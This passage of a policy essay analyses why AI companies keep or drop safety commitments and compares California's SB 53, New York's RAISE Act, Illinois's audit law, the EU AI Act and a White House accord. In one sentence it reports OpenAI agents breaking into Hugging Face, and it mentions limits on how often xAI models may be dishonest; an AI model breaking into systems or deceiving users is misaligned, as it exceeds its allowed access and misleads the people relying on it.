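Google dropped its weapons pledge after it had already broken up the team that applied it, and it replaced the pledge with nothing as specific. By contrast, Anthropic still had its officer, trust and reporting rules when it dropped its promise to pause, and it attached new duties to them. The package did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the promise, but it probably made the replacement better.

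### Cost, money and age

Seven parts give the clearest comparison, because something fairly definite happened to each.

| Part | Cost of keeping it | Would other parts stop working without it? | Could someone outside the company contest its removal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | High | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| OpenAI's profit cap | High | No | Yes, but officials let it go | Gone |
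| Anthropic's pause commitment | High | No | No | Gone |
| Anthropic's trust | Low so far | Some would | Only large shareholders | Kept |
| Google's weapons pledge | High | No | No | Gone |
| Microsoft's office and standard | Moderate | Yes | No | Kept until at least mid-2025 |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Low | No | No | Gone |

The company kept every part that other parts needed and dropped the rest. This is weaker support for bundles than it looks, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows which parts survived and can easily find links around them. For example, Google's pledge could be marked "yes" in the third column for its first few years, when a team existed to apply it.

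Cost also explains much of this pattern. Three of the four parts that disappeared were keeping a company from getting a great deal of money. The profit cap made it harder to raise capital, and in 2025 a SoftBank-led funding round could have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A reporting channel or a job title costs almost nothing, so a company might keep it for decades whether or not anything else depends on it. Anthropic's trust has also cost the company little, since the trust has not publicly opposed management.

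A company's finances affect whether it can afford to delay a launch. Mowshowitz calculates from the share filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which makes a six-week delay easy to afford. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times as much, which it can pay for only if sales keep growing. Sharma suggests that a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Otherwise, the company may find out too late that it can't afford to use its own veto.

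The effects of leadership are even harder to separate from those of structure. The same seven founders have been at Anthropic since 2021, and the trust may have lasted because they like it. Rixen and Viola would not call that path dependence. The first good test will come when most of the founders have left and the company is run by people who did not design its structure.

The parts also differ in age. With the invented 30% yearly risk of removal used earlier, a reform has a 34% chance of lasting three years (0.7³) and a 12% chance of lasting six (0.7⁶). At that rate, it is more impressive that Microsoft's office had lasted about six years by mid-2025 than that Anthropic's trust has lasted about three in its present form. Four companies are too few to adjust for any of these differences.

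Of the reforms that survived, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is the most informative because it was expensive to keep. OpenAI wanted to end that control, had investors who favoured the change, and publicly announced a plan to do it. Neither its Charter nor its safety committee prevented this. OpenAI changed course after talking to two state officials who could have taken it to court.

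## Rules a company cannot change alone

Outside enforcement, like the threat of court action that OpenAI faced in 2025, works against erosion through vetoes, deadlines and penalties. An official with a veto can refuse a change that management wants. A legal deadline makes a late report a violation, so a company can't put it off for weeks by calling it "forthcoming". A penalty gives a company more reason to keep its promises. This matters for a promise to pause on its own, which a company will keep only if breaking it would hurt the company more than pausing.

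Nearly all the new AI laws set deadlines and penalties, but only the European Union's gives officials anything close to a veto.

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None required, but the company must say how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as California |
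| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The AI Office can examine models itself |

### What the three states require

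California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how they "approach" each of ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and security (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one, so a company could comply with the law by following a framework that never requires it to stop anything.

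Some duties apply regardless of what is in a developer's framework. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most of the definition requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident may well not have qualified. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, but they cover dangers that arise before a model is launched.

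California also forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would probably not help someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's wording and tightens some of it. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California lets a company choose any "reasonable schedule" for its internal-risk summaries, while in New York a new office must agree to the schedule. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the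 statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

The Illinois General Assembly added an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company complied, where it deviated, and whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

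An outside audit is a direct remedy for decoupling, because the auditor compares the company's framework with what the company does. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The auditor also doesn't judge whether the framework is any good.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose 1% of it, or $200 million, by delaying a model. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A court might count several violations, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a manager who compared only the sums would launch the model and pay California's fine. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, so enforcement also depends on one official's priorities.

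### Europe's optional code and its binding law

The EU AI Act is binding. Developers can show that they comply with it by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

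Signatories to the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable, but they still write most of its substance themselves. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from the nonprofit METR, notes that the Code does not prescribe the template's risk tiers and safeguards, and that developers are free to adopt others.

The AI Office can challenge those choices. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Such an order could overrule management even if the company had fully followed its own framework. But orders would usually come after a release, and the office may be reluctant to issue them. A European Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Commission intends to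 maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Commission says its staff had held technical discussions with them for a year before the powers took effect.

### The conditions on OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed more on one company's structure than any of these laws do. Their conditions for OpenAI's restructuring protect the independence of its Safety and Security Committee and let the committee halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

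These conditions specify who can stop a launch, which the state laws leave to each company. They also make it less dangerous for OpenAI to loosen its Preparedness Framework, because the committee's power doesn't depend on the framework's contents.

The officials could demand this because OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general oversee charities' assets. They have no similar authority over Google or Meta. The agreements also can't make the committee use its power, so OpenAI could meet every condition even if the committee never objected to anything.

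### The right to rewrite

California requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and New York and Illinois have copied this rule. No official can refuse the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law also does not define "material modification".

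Suppose a framework says a model must pass a security test before release, and a new model fails on May 1. If the company releases it the next day, it has broken its framework and the state can seek a fine. If the company first changes "must pass" to "should normally pass", it can release the model on May 2 and has until May 31 to publish the change. A company that left the old version online in the meantime might violate the ban on misleading statements. It would also have to publish a report alongside the model on how it had followed the framework, but neither duty would stop the release.

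Meta openly made a similar change in April 2026. California's law had already taken effect, but it gave nobody outside Meta the power to object. Zhu quotes Meta's changelog, which records that the measure for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still requires strong evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

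A law that makes frameworks enforceable without setting a minimum standard also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. The state can fine a company for missing a precise target, but it will struggle to prove that the company failed to do something "as appropriate".

Even the duty to explain changes may not be working. When xAI revised its framework on June 30, 2026, it replaced a numerical limit with a general standard for how often its models may be dishonest. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published explanation for them. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the law may define "material" differently than Zhu does.

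### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic responded to the new laws by issuing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before California's law took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the new framework, which is an example of layering. The framework repeats the California law's wording on justifications almost exactly and adds a promise to keep a changelog.

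Having two documents lets Anthropic separate what the law requires from what it has chosen to promise. The pause commitment it dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary one, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear whether California could enforce that policy too, but the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which seems broad enough to include it.

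Layering may have strengthened some commitments. Zhu found that promises about security audits had moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework, where breaking them could lead to a fine. Anthropic did not say where they had moved when it explained version 3.0.

So far, though, Anthropic has changed its voluntary policy first and its compliance framework afterward. It rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in the policy on July 8, 2026, and updated the framework to match on July 24. A company that can edit the legal document to fit its latest policy has not given up much control. Anthropic had also withdrawn the three earlier versions by the time Zhu looked for them, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

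### A list of every changed commitment

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each commitment they have materially changed and say whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this requirement.

The EU Code already comes fairly close. Signatories must send the AI Office every update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. But a company can meet that duty by writing that its "procedural commitments" changed, without saying which ones. California also requires companies to justify changes, but this has not visibly helped. Companies failed to fully announce 60% of their changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five revisions after. These are too few revisions to show what effect the law had.

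A list of what a company used to promise would be particularly useful to Illinois's auditors. An auditor who has only the current framework will treat rules that were weakened in the past as the normal standard. The audit shows whether the company keeps its current promises, and the list would let the auditor compare those with the earlier ones, so the two are complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense.

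Companies could technically meet the duty by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones, as Zhu acknowledges. A list also gives nobody the power to refuse a change. Legislators could require companies to wait 60 days after publishing a looser rule before it takes effect, and bar them from ever applying it to a model they had already tested. In the May example, the company would have had to hold the model back or break its own rule. New York's financial regulator might be able to impose some of these requirements without a new law, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking authority as broad.

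### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises instead. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?* Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

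All of these commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are supposed to have hired auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. How much the standards help will depend largely on whether they cover reporting lines and budgets. If they require only that a safety team exist, a company could comply with a team that has no computing power and no way to reach the board.

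The accord could still make later rules easier to keep. A company that has already given auditors secure access to its records will have done much of the preparation for Illinois's audits before 2028, so it will have less to gain from fighting them.

### Does the law fix weak practice in place?

A law written early can make a modest practice the permanent standard. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and then made the practice compulsory. In February 2026 Microsoft, which had been discussing improvements to its framework every six months, cut back to the legal minimum of every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its changelog, quoted by Zhu, that it made the change "to align with regulatory obligations".

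A law could instead lock in a badly designed threshold. California mostly avoids this by letting companies write their own thresholds, but a company that is free to correct a mistake is also free to drop a costly promise. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices suggests a compromise. The agency reviews devices before sale and can withdraw them afterwards, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. It can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. An AI company could similarly agree with a regulator on what evidence would justify relaxing a test. This approach is unproven for general-purpose AI, and Rost notes that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device.

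### Federal override

California's law doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Alston & Bird. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override several at once.

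Illinois prepared for a milder version of this, in which the federal government sets a weaker standard but leaves state law alone. A developer may comply with the Illinois law by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule also requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. This provision would not help if Congress pre-empted the state law altogether.

### Public rules erode too

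President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and didn't need a vote in Congress because Biden had created the rule without one.

A statute is harder to undo, but lawmakers cut New York's back before it took effect. The bill passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final version drops the ban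 and cuts the largest fine to $3 million, though it adds the new office.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required yearly audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, though it is now enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

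Most of these losses came before the rules applied, when no company had hired staff or signed contracts to comply with them. Path-dependence theory predicts that rules are weakest at that stage. Other states can also restore a rule that one state has dropped. Illinois required audits two years earlier than California's draft would have. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 and 110–0 in favour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, so a developer that operates nationwide would gain little if only one state relaxed its rules.

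Anthropic's management and board could end its pause commitment in a single decision. Ending Illinois's audits would normally require a bill passed by both chambers of the state legislature and signed by the governor, an act of Congress, or a court ruling.
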